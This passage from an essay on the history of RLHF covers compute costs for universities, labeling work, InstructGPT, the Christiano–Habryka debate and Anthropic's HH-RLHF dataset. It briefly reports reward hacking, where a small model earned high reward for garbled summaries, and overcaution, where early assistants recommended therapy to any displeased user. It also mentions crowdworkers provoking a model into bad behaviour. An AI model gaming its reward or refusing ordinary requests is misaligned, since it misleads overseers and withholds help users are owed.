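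Some universities gained from the rise of deep learning. *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, October 2020) analysed 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. It used conferences outside AI to estimate how many papers each type of institution would have published at AI conferences if deep learning had not taken off in 2012. The 50 top-ranked universities published about 40 more papers per conference each year than this estimate, and the biggest technology companies published 44 more. Universities ranked between 201 and 300 published 14 fewer.

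Ahmed and Wahed attribute the divergence partly to computing power, based on the papers' topics. Companies were also hiring professors away from universities, which may have contributed. But the groups most likely to try RLHF, such as those at Stanford and Berkeley, belonged to the universities that gained, so it is hard to argue that expensive experiments shut academics out altogether.

Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academics in April 2024, by which time hardware had improved. A typical respondent could use four processors for days at a time. Better-equipped researchers could use four for weeks, or eight to 16 for days. A well-equipped group could therefore have completed one run of the smaller summarizer, but almost none could have completed a run of the larger one. Few could rent processors instead, since 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. Some also had to wait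 two or three days for a free processor, which makes it slow to fix a method that breaks often.

### Eighty contractors

Collecting the comparisons took a lot of work too. OpenAI hired about 80 contractors through a freelancing site and two labelling companies. It paid them by the hour rather than per comparison, so they had less reason to rush.

The researchers began by comparing many summaries themselves and discussing their disagreements with a few labelers. They then wrote instructions, built a website for the work and gave new labelers paid training. They did not keep those who were too slow or disagreed with them too often. Before reading the post, labelers wrote down what they understood each summary to mean, which exposed ambiguities they might have missed. They then rated their preference on a nine-point confidence scale. Between 10% and 20% of each labeler's comparisons came from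 a shared pool so the researchers could check agreement. The team also held office hours and video calls, and dismissed the weakest performers.

The training data took thousands of hours of labelers' time. If the total was 3,000 hours, each comparison took a little under three minutes, and at $15 an hour the wages would have been $45,000, about as much as the computing for one run of the larger model. Both the hours and the wage are guesses. The cost of the researchers' own time is harder to estimate. A doctoral student could have designed such a system, but doctoral students rarely spend months managing 80 people.

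The release spared other groups most of this work. A group could train a reward model entirely on the published comparisons because the 2020 method, unlike the 2019 one, did not require fresh ratings during reinforcement learning. The group would still have needed people to judge the finished summaries. At three minutes each, 500 judgements take 25 hours of labor, which universities could afford.

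### Little novelty, impressive results

NeurIPS accepted *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020) and published its four reviews, which are unusually direct evidence of what researchers could gain from this kind of work.

Two reviewers found little or nothing new in the method. One saw "very little novelty in the sense of machine learning" and thought the paper's main contribution was engineering and careful documentation. The other wrote that the paper "essentially presents nothing 'novel'", but thought the results and data were important enough to make up for that. This reviewer also called the system "unattainable to many researchers" because of the 320 GPU-days, and noted that the team had presumably trained many versions, but accepted this as a reality of such research in 2020.

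A third reviewer complained about the long training time and said that the models came from earlier work. The fourth initially gave the paper a score of 2, mostly because it was hard to follow, and also said that a close relationship with labelers "cannot be a good contribution". Work with labelers was much of what separated this project from the 2019 one, so a student deciding whether to spend a year improving human ratings could reasonably have taken the remark as a warning. After OpenAI's reply, the reviewer admitted underestimating the work, raised the score to 6 because of the impressive results, and predicted that "many interesting follow-up works will come out" of the new models and data.

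Two reviewers had made the same complaint about the novelty of Christiano's paper in 2017, and both papers were accepted anyway. Reviewers evidently overlooked a familiar method if the results were impressive enough, which mostly helped companies. OpenAI had made up for the lack of novelty with very large models, tens of thousands of comparisons and summaries that people preferred to human-written ones. A university group that repeated the work with a smaller model would have had less impressive results to make up for using a familiar method.

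Four anonymous reviews of one accepted paper are weak evidence about the whole field, and they don't directly show how reviewers would have treated a new algorithm tested on OpenAI's data. Besiroglu and colleagues, writing about universities more generally, suggest that companies value small improvements in well-explored areas more than academics do, because such areas offer fewer new scientific insights.

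### Were there many follow-ups?

The fourth reviewer's prediction came true. By 2024, the Reddit summarization task was one of the most popular tests for RLHF methods. It is less clear how much university groups did with the data before 2023.

The survey by Kirk and colleagues includes ten company-led papers, which suggests that university groups did little RLHF with the comparisons from the 2020 work. But Kirk and colleagues looked for work that trained or adapted language models, so they could easily have missed papers that used the comparisons for something else, such as testing automatic measures of summary quality. No count of those papers seems to exist.

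Several projects would have been cheap. The reward model is the easiest part to train because it needs only ordinary fine-tuning on the published comparisons. Hugging Face's *Summarization Example* reports that a small GPT-2 trained this way predicted slightly over 60% of choices correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Labelers agreed with each other only about 72% of the time, so even a perfect model could not have scored much higher. Stiennon's team found that doubling the number of comparisons raised a reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. At that rate, a model with 160 million parameters would be only about five points less accurate than one with 1.3 billion.

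A group could also have improved summaries without any reinforcement learning. In a method called best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N summaries, the reward model scores them, and the program keeps the highest-scoring one. Stiennon's team used it to compare the reward model with ROUGE, and found that choosing by ROUGE stopped helping sooner and produced worse summaries. The method changes the output only moderately. Its KL divergence from the original model is

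log N − (N − 1)/N

which is about 3.2 for N = 64, compared with 18 for the small RLHF model. To test it on 1,000 posts, a group would have to generate 64,000 summaries, far fewer than the million that OpenAI used in training, and would not have to update any model. OpenAI had released both of the models this requires.

Some of the ten company-led papers in the survey used a reward model in this way, so companies seem to have led even work that did not need an expensive reinforcement learning run. A shortage of computing power at universities does not explain this well, although some of those projects used models that would also have been expensive for universities to run.

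### Why the open reproduction took until 2024

In 2024 Shengyi Huang, Michael Noukhovitch and colleagues published *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, the first open reproduction of how OpenAI's summaries improved with model size. Huang had also helped to rebuild the GPT-2 system. Academics contributed to the project, but a company, Hugging Face, led it and supplied the computing. Some co-authors were at the Mila institute in Montreal and others at the Chinese company NetEase.

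The team started from Pythia, a family of open base models, and trained versions with roughly 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, judged the summaries in place of people and picked those from the best 6.9-billion-parameter model over the human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. That figure is not directly comparable with OpenAI's 70%, since the judges were different, but summaries clearly got better as the models grew.

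The smallest model size, which a university could most easily have afforded, was much less reliable. In two runs, the model drifted far from its starting point and received high rewards for very poor summaries, some of which ran sentences together without spaces. GPT-3.5 preferred these models' summaries less than 20% of the time. OpenAI's 1.3-billion-parameter model had worked well, so size alone does not make the method fail. But a group trying the method in 2021 could have lost several weeks of computing to failures like these.

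The paper lists more than 20 details that the team had to get right. For example, programmers often use one token both to mark the end of a text and to fill unused space. Training ignores the filler and therefore the end marker too, so the model never learns to stop. The reward model's score is also meaningful only at the end marker. The team suspected that OpenAI had given summaries without one a reward of −1, a rule similar to the full-stop rule that had spoiled Branwen's experiment with music.

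The team that reproduced the work had to guess some of what OpenAI had done. It knew that OpenAI had trained on a million summaries and assumed that these came from repeated passes over about 117,000 posts. An appendix by Stiennon and colleagues describes a set of 287,790 posts for this step, so the guess was probably wrong. The reproduction worked anyway, but someone whose run had failed would have had one more possible cause to investigate.

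Huang and colleagues give three reasons why outsiders had struggled to reproduce OpenAI's RLHF work, including its later work on general instructions: small details can ruin training, answers to such instructions are hard to evaluate, and each run takes a long time. They chose summarization because short texts are easier to judge and faster to train on. They also simplified tuning by using one learning rate throughout.

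The team had resources that were not available in 2020. Pythia offered open models in a range of sizes, including one as large as the summarizer OpenAI had withheld. GPT-3.5 could judge summaries, which removed the need to hire and supervise people to do it. Hugging Face had servers with eight H100s, two generations newer than the V100. Even so, the team had to move two of the four networks out of the processors' memory to train its largest model.

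Better software could reduce these demands. Two write-ups hosted by the company Weights & Biases, *Learning to Summarize using trlx* and *Implementing RLHF*, describe trlX, a library that handles the reinforcement learning step across many machines. One version of the summarizer started from GPT-J, an open model with about six billion parameters released in 2021. Only the top eight layers were trained, so the model in training and its frozen copy could share the rest and use much less memory. Part of the hardware barrier in 2020 was therefore a lack of know-how, which a group with good engineers might have overcome.

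### Compute and novelty together

A lack of computing power is enough to explain why university groups did not repeat the work with the 6.7-billion-parameter model. Hardly any had the hardware, and those that did would also have needed a base model. No plausible change in what reviewers wanted would have altered this.

A well-equipped group could have trained the smaller, 1.3-billion-parameter model, but only by giving up a server for a week per attempt and writing the missing code. It had little reason to try, because the result would have been a smaller version of published work, and reviewers had just complained that the larger version was not new.

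The complaint about novelty applies less to questions nobody had thoroughly studied, such as how labelers disagree, how to train a better reward model from the same comparisons, and how to stop a model from exploiting its reward model. A university group could have started on all of these with the public data and a few processors. If few groups did so before 2023, computing costs and reviewers' taste for novelty don't fully explain it, and the groups may not have considered the subject important.

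The reaction to BERT, an open language model that Google released in 2018, suggests that academics would readily build on a company's model if they could test ideas quickly and publish what they found. Researchers mostly used BERT to classify text rather than write it, and fine-tuning it took very little computing. Lee, Puerto and colleagues cite a closely related model that took about seven minutes to fine-tune on one gaming card. According to Besiroglu and colleagues, the number of NeurIPS papers that studied BERT or its relatives more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, reaching 65.

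Experiments with BERT needed little compute and had an interested audience, so its example doesn't show which mattered more. For RLHF, compute was probably the harder obstacle. A group could have answered the complaint about novelty by inventing a new algorithm, but it would then have had to compare that algorithm with OpenAI's, at about 62 GPU-days per run.

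## InstructGPT and the dispute over demand before ChatGPT

OpenAI designed InstructGPT to carry out almost any instruction that a customer typed, from drafting a story to answering a question, whereas the 2020 model only summarized text. It made the InstructGPT models the default on its paid service in January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT, and published the paper in March. OpenAI now had customers for its results, and it kept most of the materials to itself, including the weights and the human ratings. In 2019 it had given academics code and ratings for results that few people needed.

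### From summaries to instructions

Ouyang and colleagues started from GPT-3 in three sizes, with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. They hired about 40 contractors and chose them partly by testing how well they recognised harmful or sensitive text. The training used three sets of prompts:

- about 13,000 for the initial fine-tuning on answers written by labelers
- about 33,000 for the reward model, with labelers ranking several answers to each prompt
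- about 31,000 for PPO, with no human ratings.

A labeler produces more comparisons by ranking several answers than by choosing between two. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 6 for four answers and 36 for nine. Labelers ranked four to nine answers at a time, so the 33,000 prompts yielded between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, while the 2020 release had contained about 65,000.

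The same answer appears in up to eight of these comparisons. When the team shuffled all the comparisons together, the reward model trained on each answer so often that it memorised the training data and predicted new choices badly. The team therefore put all the comparisons from one prompt into a single update and averaged the loss over them. This was also faster, because the network had to process each answer only once.

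The reinforcement learning step had one new ingredient. To limit the losses on public benchmarks, the team added a second term to the quantity that training tries to make large:

average of [ r(x, y) − β log (π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) ] + γ × average of [ log π(text) ]

The first part is the familiar reward with its KL penalty. The second part, averaged over ordinary text from GPT-3's original training data, rewards the model for still predicting such text well, and γ sets its weight. Adding this second part greatly reduced the performance losses, although InstructGPT still trailed GPT-3 on translation and two reading tests. Raising the KL penalty instead worked less well.

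OpenAI took most of its prompts from people using earlier versions of InstructGPT. Labelers had to write prompts to train the first of those versions, because people rarely typed instructions into plain GPT-3. A university group could have started the same way, but it would have lacked the real requests that OpenAI received once people were using the model. Real requests mattered much less when the task was to summarize Reddit posts.

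### People preferred a model a hundredth of the size

The team tested the models on prompts from customers whose data it had not used in training. Labelers preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labelers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions. A separate group of labelers, who had produced none of the training data, had similar preferences.

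In tasks where the answer should have used only information in the prompt, the model also added something false or unsupported less often than GPT-3, 21% of the time compared with 41%. It was still easy to fool with a false premise. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the largest version offered several possible reasons.

The most informative comparison for academics was between InstructGPT and models trained on their own field's datasets. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of public language tasks with written instructions. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues thought this was partly because public datasets are weighted towards tasks that a program can mark, such as classification and question answering. Those tasks made up about 18% of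 customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

These percentages measure the gap between outside demand and academic reward. A doctoral student who raised scores on the public tasks would have had a clear result to publish, but OpenAI's customers seldom requested that kind of work.

### Two per cent of the cost of GPT-3

Ouyang and colleagues reported the computation they used in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a million billion calculations per second for 24 hours. For comparison with the summarizer, the last two columns here are estimates for V100 processors, assuming a speed of 40 trillion calculations per second, about a third of their peak, and Amazon's price of $31 an hour for eight.

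| Step, for 175 billion parameters | Petaflop/s-days | Share of pretraining | GPU-days (estimated) | Rental cost (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining GPT-3 | 3,640 | 100% | 91,000 | $8.5 million |
| Fine-tuning on labelers' answers | 4.9 | 0.1% | 120 | $11,000 |
| Reinforcement learning | 60 | 1.6% | 1,500 | $140,000 |

For OpenAI, which had already paid for GPT-3, tuning was inexpensive. It added less than 2% to the computing used to train the model, yet it did more to satisfy labelers than a hundredfold increase in model size. The team concluded that, at least for requests like those of OpenAI's customers, companies would do better to spend more on tuning existing models than on training larger ones.

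A university group did not have GPT-3, so its costs would have been very different. Even with the weights, it could not have trained the largest version. The four networks would have needed about 3,600 gigabytes of memory, or more than 110 of the larger V100s. This estimate counts memory in the same way as for the summarizer and assumes that the reward model and value network had 6 billion parameters each.

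The smallest version also used the 6-billion-parameter reward model, but all four networks would have fitted into about 150 gigabytes, which a single server with eight V100s could hold. If the work is roughly proportional to the total number of parameters, the reinforcement learning took around 60 GPU-days, about the same as for the small summarizer. So a well-equipped university group had enough computing power for the model that beat GPT-3. It would still have had to find a base model, write the code, and collect the prompts, answers and rankings itself. It is less certain that an open base model of the time would have been good enough.

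### What outsiders could do through the paid interface

OpenAI published samples of InstructGPT's output on public language tasks and sold access to the models. With these, an outside researcher could compare GPT-3 with its tuned successors, ask people which answers they preferred, or train a separate reward model and use it to pick the best of several answers, but could not run PPO. Researchers without contacts at OpenAI may also have waited longer for access, because for most of the project OpenAI admitted users from a waitlist that had begun with its employees' contacts.

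*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), a project that included researchers at New York University, is a good example of what was possible. It replaced preference comparisons with written comments. A model wrote a first answer, a person explained what was wrong with it, and the model wrote several revisions. A scoring function picked the revision that best took the comment into account. The researchers then fine-tuned a model on the chosen revisions so that it learned to write the better answer on the first try.

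This method uses no reinforcement learning. Its last step is ordinary fine-tuning, which a company can offer as a service without sharing the model's weights. A written comment also carries more information than a choice between two answers, which matters to a group that can afford only a few human judgements.

The method depends on the model understanding the comment, so the researchers tested this on a simple task, removing specified offensive words from a sentence. They ran GPT-3 and InstructGPT in four sizes:

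| Approximate number of parameters | GPT-3, correct | InstructGPT, correct |
|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 1.3 billion | 1.1% | 2.5% |
| 6.7 billion | 8.7% | 5.4% |
| 175 billion | 38.5% | 35.6% |

InstructGPT's training did not help at the two larger model sizes, and the small differences at the largest could be chance. The effect of model size is clear. A group that could only run models on its own gaming graphics cards would have tried the idea, seen it fail about 98 times in 100, and probably dropped it. Through the paid interface, the group could learn that the idea begins to work in a model far too large for any university to train.

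Paid access was therefore a substitute for open weights on some questions about human feedback, and it let academics work at a scale they could not otherwise reach. It did not help with questions specific to RLHF, such as why PPO runs fail or how a model learns to exploit its reward model. Outsiders also couldn't be sure how OpenAI had trained the model they were paying for. One commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, citing OpenAI's index of its models, pointed out that text-davinci-002, which customers could use from about March 2022, seems to have learned by imitating the outputs that human reviewers had rated highest. OpenAI did train its successor, text-davinci-003, with PPO against a reward model, but released it only days before ChatGPT.

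This also complicates the evidence about demand. Customers in 2022 were paying for models that OpenAI had tuned with human judgements, but for much of the year the model they used may not have been trained with reinforcement learning. Their purchases show that people wanted models that followed instructions, but are weaker evidence of whether such models required RLHF.

### How the work looked in March 2021

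A year before the InstructGPT paper, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk, published an essay urging more people to do this kind of work. Her example was medical advice. GPT-3 had been trained on a huge amount of text about illness and could perhaps have given better advice than strangers on Reddit, but it tended to continue the conversation as a random internet user might. She wanted researchers to find ways to draw out what such a model had learned, in areas where no simple formula could score its answers.

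Cotra suggested an experiment she called "sandwiching". Researchers would pick a task at which a model was potentially better than one group, such as laypeople, and worse than another, such as doctors. They would then try to help the laypeople train the model to answer as the doctors would, without using the doctors' knowledge in training. The doctors could check at the end whether it had worked.

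She wrote that such work had become possible only very recently, and mostly in industry laboratories. In her view, until about 2019 researchers had no access to models that could outperform people on these loosely defined tasks, and those who worried about AI risk had largely chosen their research topics before then. The results on removing offensive words fit this supply-side explanation well.

Other parts of the essay suggest that even companies had little interest. Cotra thought it reasonably likely that if Paul Christiano had not led the 2020 summarization project, nobody would have produced a human-feedback paper of similar scale and quality for another year or so. She guessed that total funding for projects using human demonstrations and feedback was at most hundreds of millions of dollars a year. She wrote that most commercial money went into specific applications such as self-driving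 cars or into making general models larger. When a commenter suggested that the work was already standard, she doubted that people motivated by profit were doing much of it, because it did not yet seem very profitable.

Her guess about Christiano can't be tested directly. Böhm's group in Darmstadt had already trained a summarizer on human ratings in 2019, so he was not the only one with the idea, but nobody else had worked at close to the scale of the 2020 project. If one person could advance the field by a year, few people with access to large models were trying. A shortage of computing power can't easily explain that, since the companies had plenty.

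### Christiano and Habryka on whether RLHF mattered commercially

Two months after ChatGPT's launch, Christiano (2023) used *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* to answer critics who thought his work had done harm by making AI more profitable and so speeding up its development. The argument was about AI risk, but it is relevant to universities because it depended on how much anyone outside the safety teams wanted RLHF before ChatGPT.

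Christiano's account suggests that commercial demand had little to do with how the work began. Before 2017, he wrote, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought that training AI on expensive human evaluations was impractical. He wanted to show that it was practical so that people would move on to harder problems, such as supervising an AI on tasks that people cannot judge unaided. He had considered using only simulated feedback in the 2017 project, until his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that real human feedback would be more convincing. That year, a prototype with an older kind of language model did not look good enough to pursue. After the 2020 summarization work, some of his colleagues began applying the method to products, which led to InstructGPT.

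OpenAI worked on RLHF for several years before it had customers for it. University groups could in principle have done the same, since academics often work on things nobody will pay for yet. But OpenAI had a few people who believed in the project for their own reasons, and it was willing to pay for engineers and labelers.

Christiano wrote that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". He argued that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that cruder fixes could deal with many of the obvious problems. He expected RLHF to matter more as models improved, but thought that by then somebody would certainly have done it anyway.

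Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind LessWrong, disagreed strongly in the comments. He thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3 and credited it with most of ChatGPT's success. He also doubted that others would have done the work, noting that more than two years after GPT-3 he knew of no other laboratory focused on making AI more capable that had built its own RLHF system. He did not count Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

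The ten company-led papers in the survey by Kirk and colleagues allow a rough check of Habryka's observation. Nine came from OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind. DeepMind fits the observation because Geoffrey Irving, who had started OpenAI's larger project on language models in 2018, later moved there. The tenth paper came from Baidu, which has no obvious tie to these teams. The observation therefore holds up fairly well for published work, but it is less reliable as a claim about what companies were doing, because they do not have to publish what they build.

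Christiano replied that he had always held that RLHF would come sooner or later. He said his team had done it before it was commercially important, and others would have done it once it was. His example was John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3's success, and Christiano thought he would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good. Habryka was unimpressed by this example because Schulman also cared about safety and worked at the same company as Christiano. He wanted an example of a team with no connection to Christiano.

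### Was imitation nearly as good?

Christiano and Habryka disagreed most about what would have happened if OpenAI had trained its chatbot only on examples of good dialogue. Christiano thought the effect on the public would have been very similar. Habryka thought that good examples would have been much harder to produce, and that reinforcement learning gave a company finer control over what the model would avoid saying.

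InstructGPT's results give Habryka some support. Ouyang and colleagues compared it with the same model after the imitation step alone, and labelers preferred the full version about 73% of the time. That is a clear advantage, but the figure doesn't show how strongly people preferred the full version or what they would have paid for the difference. Reinforcement learning also used 12 times as much computing as imitation.

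Users of the paid service were divided. One commenter who had worked with the models on most days for a year noticed a large improvement from the original GPT-3 to text-davinci-002, and a much less obvious one from there to text-davinci-003, which was trained with PPO. The newer models also had a better base model, so the first improvement can't be attributed to human feedback alone. The second is a better test of human feedback, but OpenAI could have changed the training data at the same time. Another commenter had found text-davinci-002 unimpressive in small tests of conversation, but found ChatGPT much better from the first day.

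Cotra sided with Christiano. She attributed most of the excitement to a free and convenient chat window, and guessed that a journalist or investor would have been about as impressed by a model that relied on imitation and clever prompts.

A few weeks later Habryka cited Microsoft's new Bing chatbot as further evidence. He considered it commercially unviable because it behaved so badly in public, and he believed Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, though this belief rested on guesses by people outside the company. Another commenter replied that good supervised training would have avoided some of the chatbot's faults, such as constant repetition, so Microsoft may simply have done a poor job.

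One suggestion from the discussion could reconcile much of this. RLHF may improve a model's good answers only a little but do more to prevent bad ones. It would then be valuable to a company worried about embarrassing headlines, but much less interesting to a researcher who reports average benchmark scores.

### If it was worth so much, why did nobody else do it?

Habryka recalled, though he said he might be misremembering, that Christiano had once defended his view with an argument from efficiency. The argument was that if RLHF removed a serious obstacle to making money, people who wanted to make money would have been working on it, and since they weren't, it probably didn't. This reasoning holds only if other companies were not working on RLHF, knew its value, were able to build it, and had no better use for their people and money.

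Published papers suggest that most other companies did stay away from reinforcement learning from human feedback. But OpenAI's staff were turning the summarization method into a product well before ChatGPT, so by 2022 the actions of the company with the most direct experience counted against the argument.

Other companies probably did not know what they were missing. Until March 2022, the public evidence for RLHF consisted of Atari games, simulated robots, cheerful or descriptive prose, and summaries. Habryka wrote that he had been telling people for two years that RLHF would remove commercial obstacles, and that this claim was the main point of disagreement in those conversations. Since people who followed the subject closely disagreed, a manager at another company is unlikely to have been certain.

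Reinforcement learning from human feedback was slow to build, even for people convinced of its value. Christiano planned to finish a version for language models in the first half of 2018, but it came out in September 2019. The team had to write a lot of software first. A rival that read the InstructGPT paper in March 2022 would have had more guidance, but only about nine months to use it before ChatGPT came out.

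Companies plainly thought they had a better use for their money, which was training larger models. The InstructGPT results suggest that this was partly a mistake. If people preferred a tuned model to one a hundred times its size, and tuning cost under 2% as much as pretraining, then nearly everyone had overlooked a good opportunity. The efficiency argument depends on such opportunities being taken quickly.

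How much the absence of rivals should change one's mind depends mainly on how quickly a rival could have appeared:

odds after = odds before × P(no rivals, if RLHF is valuable) / P(no rivals, if it is not)

An example with invented numbers starts from even odds that RLHF was commercially valuable, and assumes that rivals would have been absent 95% of the time if it was not. If companies were slow to notice and build, rivals might also have been absent 60% of the time when it was valuable, and their absence would lower the probability that it was valuable from 50% to 39%. If any competent company could have noticed and copied the method within months, rivals would have been absent perhaps 5% of the time when it was valuable, and the probability would fall to 5%. The history looks much more like the slow case, so the lack of rivals is weak evidence that RLHF had little commercial value.

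It is weaker still as evidence about universities, which do not earn money from better products. Christiano's view that somebody would have done the work anyway might have discouraged an academic who shared that view. When a commenter argued that work others would have done has no net effect, Christiano answered that doing it sooner matters, and that this is the main effect of most science. That is true for the world, but a doctoral student who expects a company to publish the same result within a year at a hundred times the scale has good reason to choose another topic. Some people who worried about AI risk wondered whether safety researchers should leave RLHF to companies, which needed it for their products, and work on the problems it would not solve.

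Research beyond basic RLHF might have attracted academics because it was new, but it also needed models that only a few companies had. Christiano had expected methods such as debate, in which two AI systems argue and a person judges, to start giving interesting results with models of around 7 billion parameters. His estimate was too low by about two orders of magnitude.

### How a customer's wishes reach a professor

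Even if companies had badly wanted better RLHF in early 2022, their demand would have influenced university research only through jobs, company partners, reviewers or grants. A customer who pays OpenAI for a better chatbot does not add to a professor's budget or publication list.

Jobs are probably the most direct link between demand and university research. Students choose topics partly by who will hire them, and professors want their students to do well. But in March 2021 Cotra described the small number of organisations offering jobs in this kind of work as a major bottleneck. A student who saw InstructGPT and changed topic in the spring of 2022 would have had little finished work by ChatGPT's release that November. Hiring can also reduce university research, because a company that recruits a student also gets that student's papers.

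A company partner can give a university group both demand and materials. That had happened with eBay's shopper ratings and with the interns at Uber, but not with InstructGPT, where all 20 people named on the paper did the work at OpenAI. A partnership with OpenAI would have helped a university group more than one with eBay, because the group could not otherwise get GPT-3's weights or its customers' prompts.

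Reviewers respond to demand less directly. People who use a system every week are more likely to find a paper about it interesting, and from 2022 many language researchers could use InstructGPT. This might have softened the complaints about novelty that reviewers had made in 2017 and 2020. It would also have raised their expectations, because they could now ask for a comparison between a university's small model and OpenAI's, and the small model would usually have done badly.

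Demand from funders changed visibly before InstructGPT. In her March 2021 essay, Cotra wrote that Open Philanthropy was very uncertain whether to make such work a priority and was not seeking applications on the topic. Later that year the foundation called for research proposals, including from academics, and listed techniques for improving human feedback among the subjects. University researchers who wanted to work on the problem now had, for the first time, a funder that had asked for it.

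The call came too late to reveal much about the years before ChatGPT. Researchers had to write proposals, wait for decisions, and then hire students and labelers, so most papers it funded would have appeared in 2023 or later. No one seems to have counted the university work on RLHF that it funded. A count would not have settled whether demand or supply had been missing, because a grant changes both. It rewards a professor for choosing the topic and pays for processors and labelers.

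## Anthropic's open dataset of human preferences in 2022

OpenAI did not release the human ratings behind InstructGPT. In April 2022, about a month after the InstructGPT paper, Anthropic began releasing ratings for a similar assistant, in the form of comparisons now known as the HH-RLHF dataset. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained the assistant. A university group that wanted to train a general assistant no longer had to pay for ratings, but it still needed code, computing power and a base model.

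### Two replies at every turn

Crowdworkers chatted with a 52-billion-parameter language model. At each turn the model offered two replies, the worker picked one, and the conversation continued with that reply. For the helpfulness data, workers asked for help with any text-based task and picked the better reply. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour, such as helping to plan a bank robbery, and picked the worse reply. A conversation typically produced about four comparisons.

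| Where the replies came from | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| The starting model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The starting model, with an early reward model picking the best of several replies, usually 16 | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| RLHF models, updated about once a week for five weeks | 22,000 | 0 |
| Total | 118,000 | 44,000 |

Meta's paper *Llama 2* (2023) counts slightly more comparisons in the public data, 122,387 for helpfulness and 43,966 for harmlessness. The total is about two and a half times the number OpenAI had released for summaries. If each comparison took three minutes and workers earned $15 an hour, the same guesses used earlier for the summarization work, collecting 162,000 comparisons would have cost about $120,000 in wages.

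Anthropic supervised its workers less closely than OpenAI had. It chose them by how well they wrote, not by how often they agreed with the researchers, and hoped that variety would make up for errors. Researchers and workers agreed on only about 63% of choices, compared with 77% for OpenAI's summaries. Workers often preferred replies with broken web links.

The dataset also supplied prompts for reinforcement learning. Bai and colleagues reused 137,000 from the comparisons and had a language model write another 369,000. They skipped the step in which people write example answers, so a group that followed their method would have avoided that expense too.

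The harmlessness data came out later than the helpfulness data. Workers always picked the worse reply when collecting it, so the conversations rarely showed a good way to answer a harmful request. Early versions of the assistant learned to be overcautious and recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness data or only on the harmlessness data did much worse than chance on the other set. These problems already appear in the reward model, so a university group could have studied them with ordinary fine-tuning.

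A small reward model would have been good enough for much of this. For the helpfulness data, Bai and colleagues fitted the formula

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000)

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons. If the logarithms are natural, a reward model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 80,000 comparisons predicts 69% of choices correctly, and one with 52 billion predicts 71.5%. Larger reward models had another advantage, though. They were harder for the model in training to exploit.

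### Small models lost ability and large ones gained it

Bai and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each about four times as large as the last. They tested the models on public benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and reading. Models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters got worse after RLHF, a loss that Bai and colleagues call an "alignment tax". The two largest improved when answering without examples and did about as well as before with examples. The pattern was the same on programming tests. Small models were also harder to train, and the team could not train a 3-billion-parameter code model stably.

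The model sizes that universities could most easily afford were the ones that lost ground on the benchmarks reviewers look at. Bai and colleagues also warned that studying only small models could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones, which gave reviewers another reason to doubt a university's results.

The boundary of 10 billion parameters is approximate. Each model the team tested was about four times the size of the last, and none had between roughly 3 billion and 13 billion parameters. GPT-J, the most practical open model for a university, fell within that gap at 6 billion.

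Size may not be the only cause of the losses. Nearly all the replies that workers compared came from 52-billion-parameter models, so a much smaller model trained against the resulting reward model produced text unlike the replies the reward model had been trained on. Bai and colleagues mention this mismatch as a possible reason. A university group could have collected new comparisons of a small model's replies, but it would have had to pay for ratings again.

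### The open models available by November 2022

Researchers could download several language models much stronger than GPT-2. LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can guess the last word of a passage, allows a rough comparison with GPT-3. The scores below are for models that saw no worked examples. The memory figures use the earlier estimate of 40 bytes per parameter for RLHF with four networks of equal size.

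| Model | Developer | Released | Parameters | LAMBADA score | Memory for RLHF (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | Google | October 2019 | up to 11 billion | not comparable | up to 440 gigabytes |
| GPT-J | EleutherAI | mid-2021 | 6 billion | 70% | 240 gigabytes |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | February 2022 | 20 billion | 72% | 800 gigabytes |
| OPT | Meta | May 2022 | up to 175 billion | 75% (largest) | up to 7,000 gigabytes |
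| BLOOM | BigScience | July 2022 | 176 billion | 67% | 7,000 gigabytes |
| Flan-T5 | Google | October 2022 | up to 11 billion | not comparable | up to 440 gigabytes |
| GPT-3, for comparison | OpenAI | not open | 1.3 billion | 64% | 50 gigabytes |
| GPT-3, for comparison | OpenAI | not open | 6.7 billion | 70% | 270 gigabytes |
| GPT-3, for comparison | OpenAI | not open | 175 billion | 76% | 7,000 gigabytes |

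EleutherAI is a research collective started by volunteers, and BigScience was an international collaboration organised by Hugging Face. The GPT-3 and GPT-J scores come from the models' developers, and the OPT and BLOOM scores come from a Tsinghua University team that was testing its own large model. Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues (2023) measured the GPT-NeoX-20B score in *trlX*. The teams ran the tests slightly differently, so a gap of one or two points means little. BLOOM scored low partly because it was trained on dozens of languages and the test is in English.

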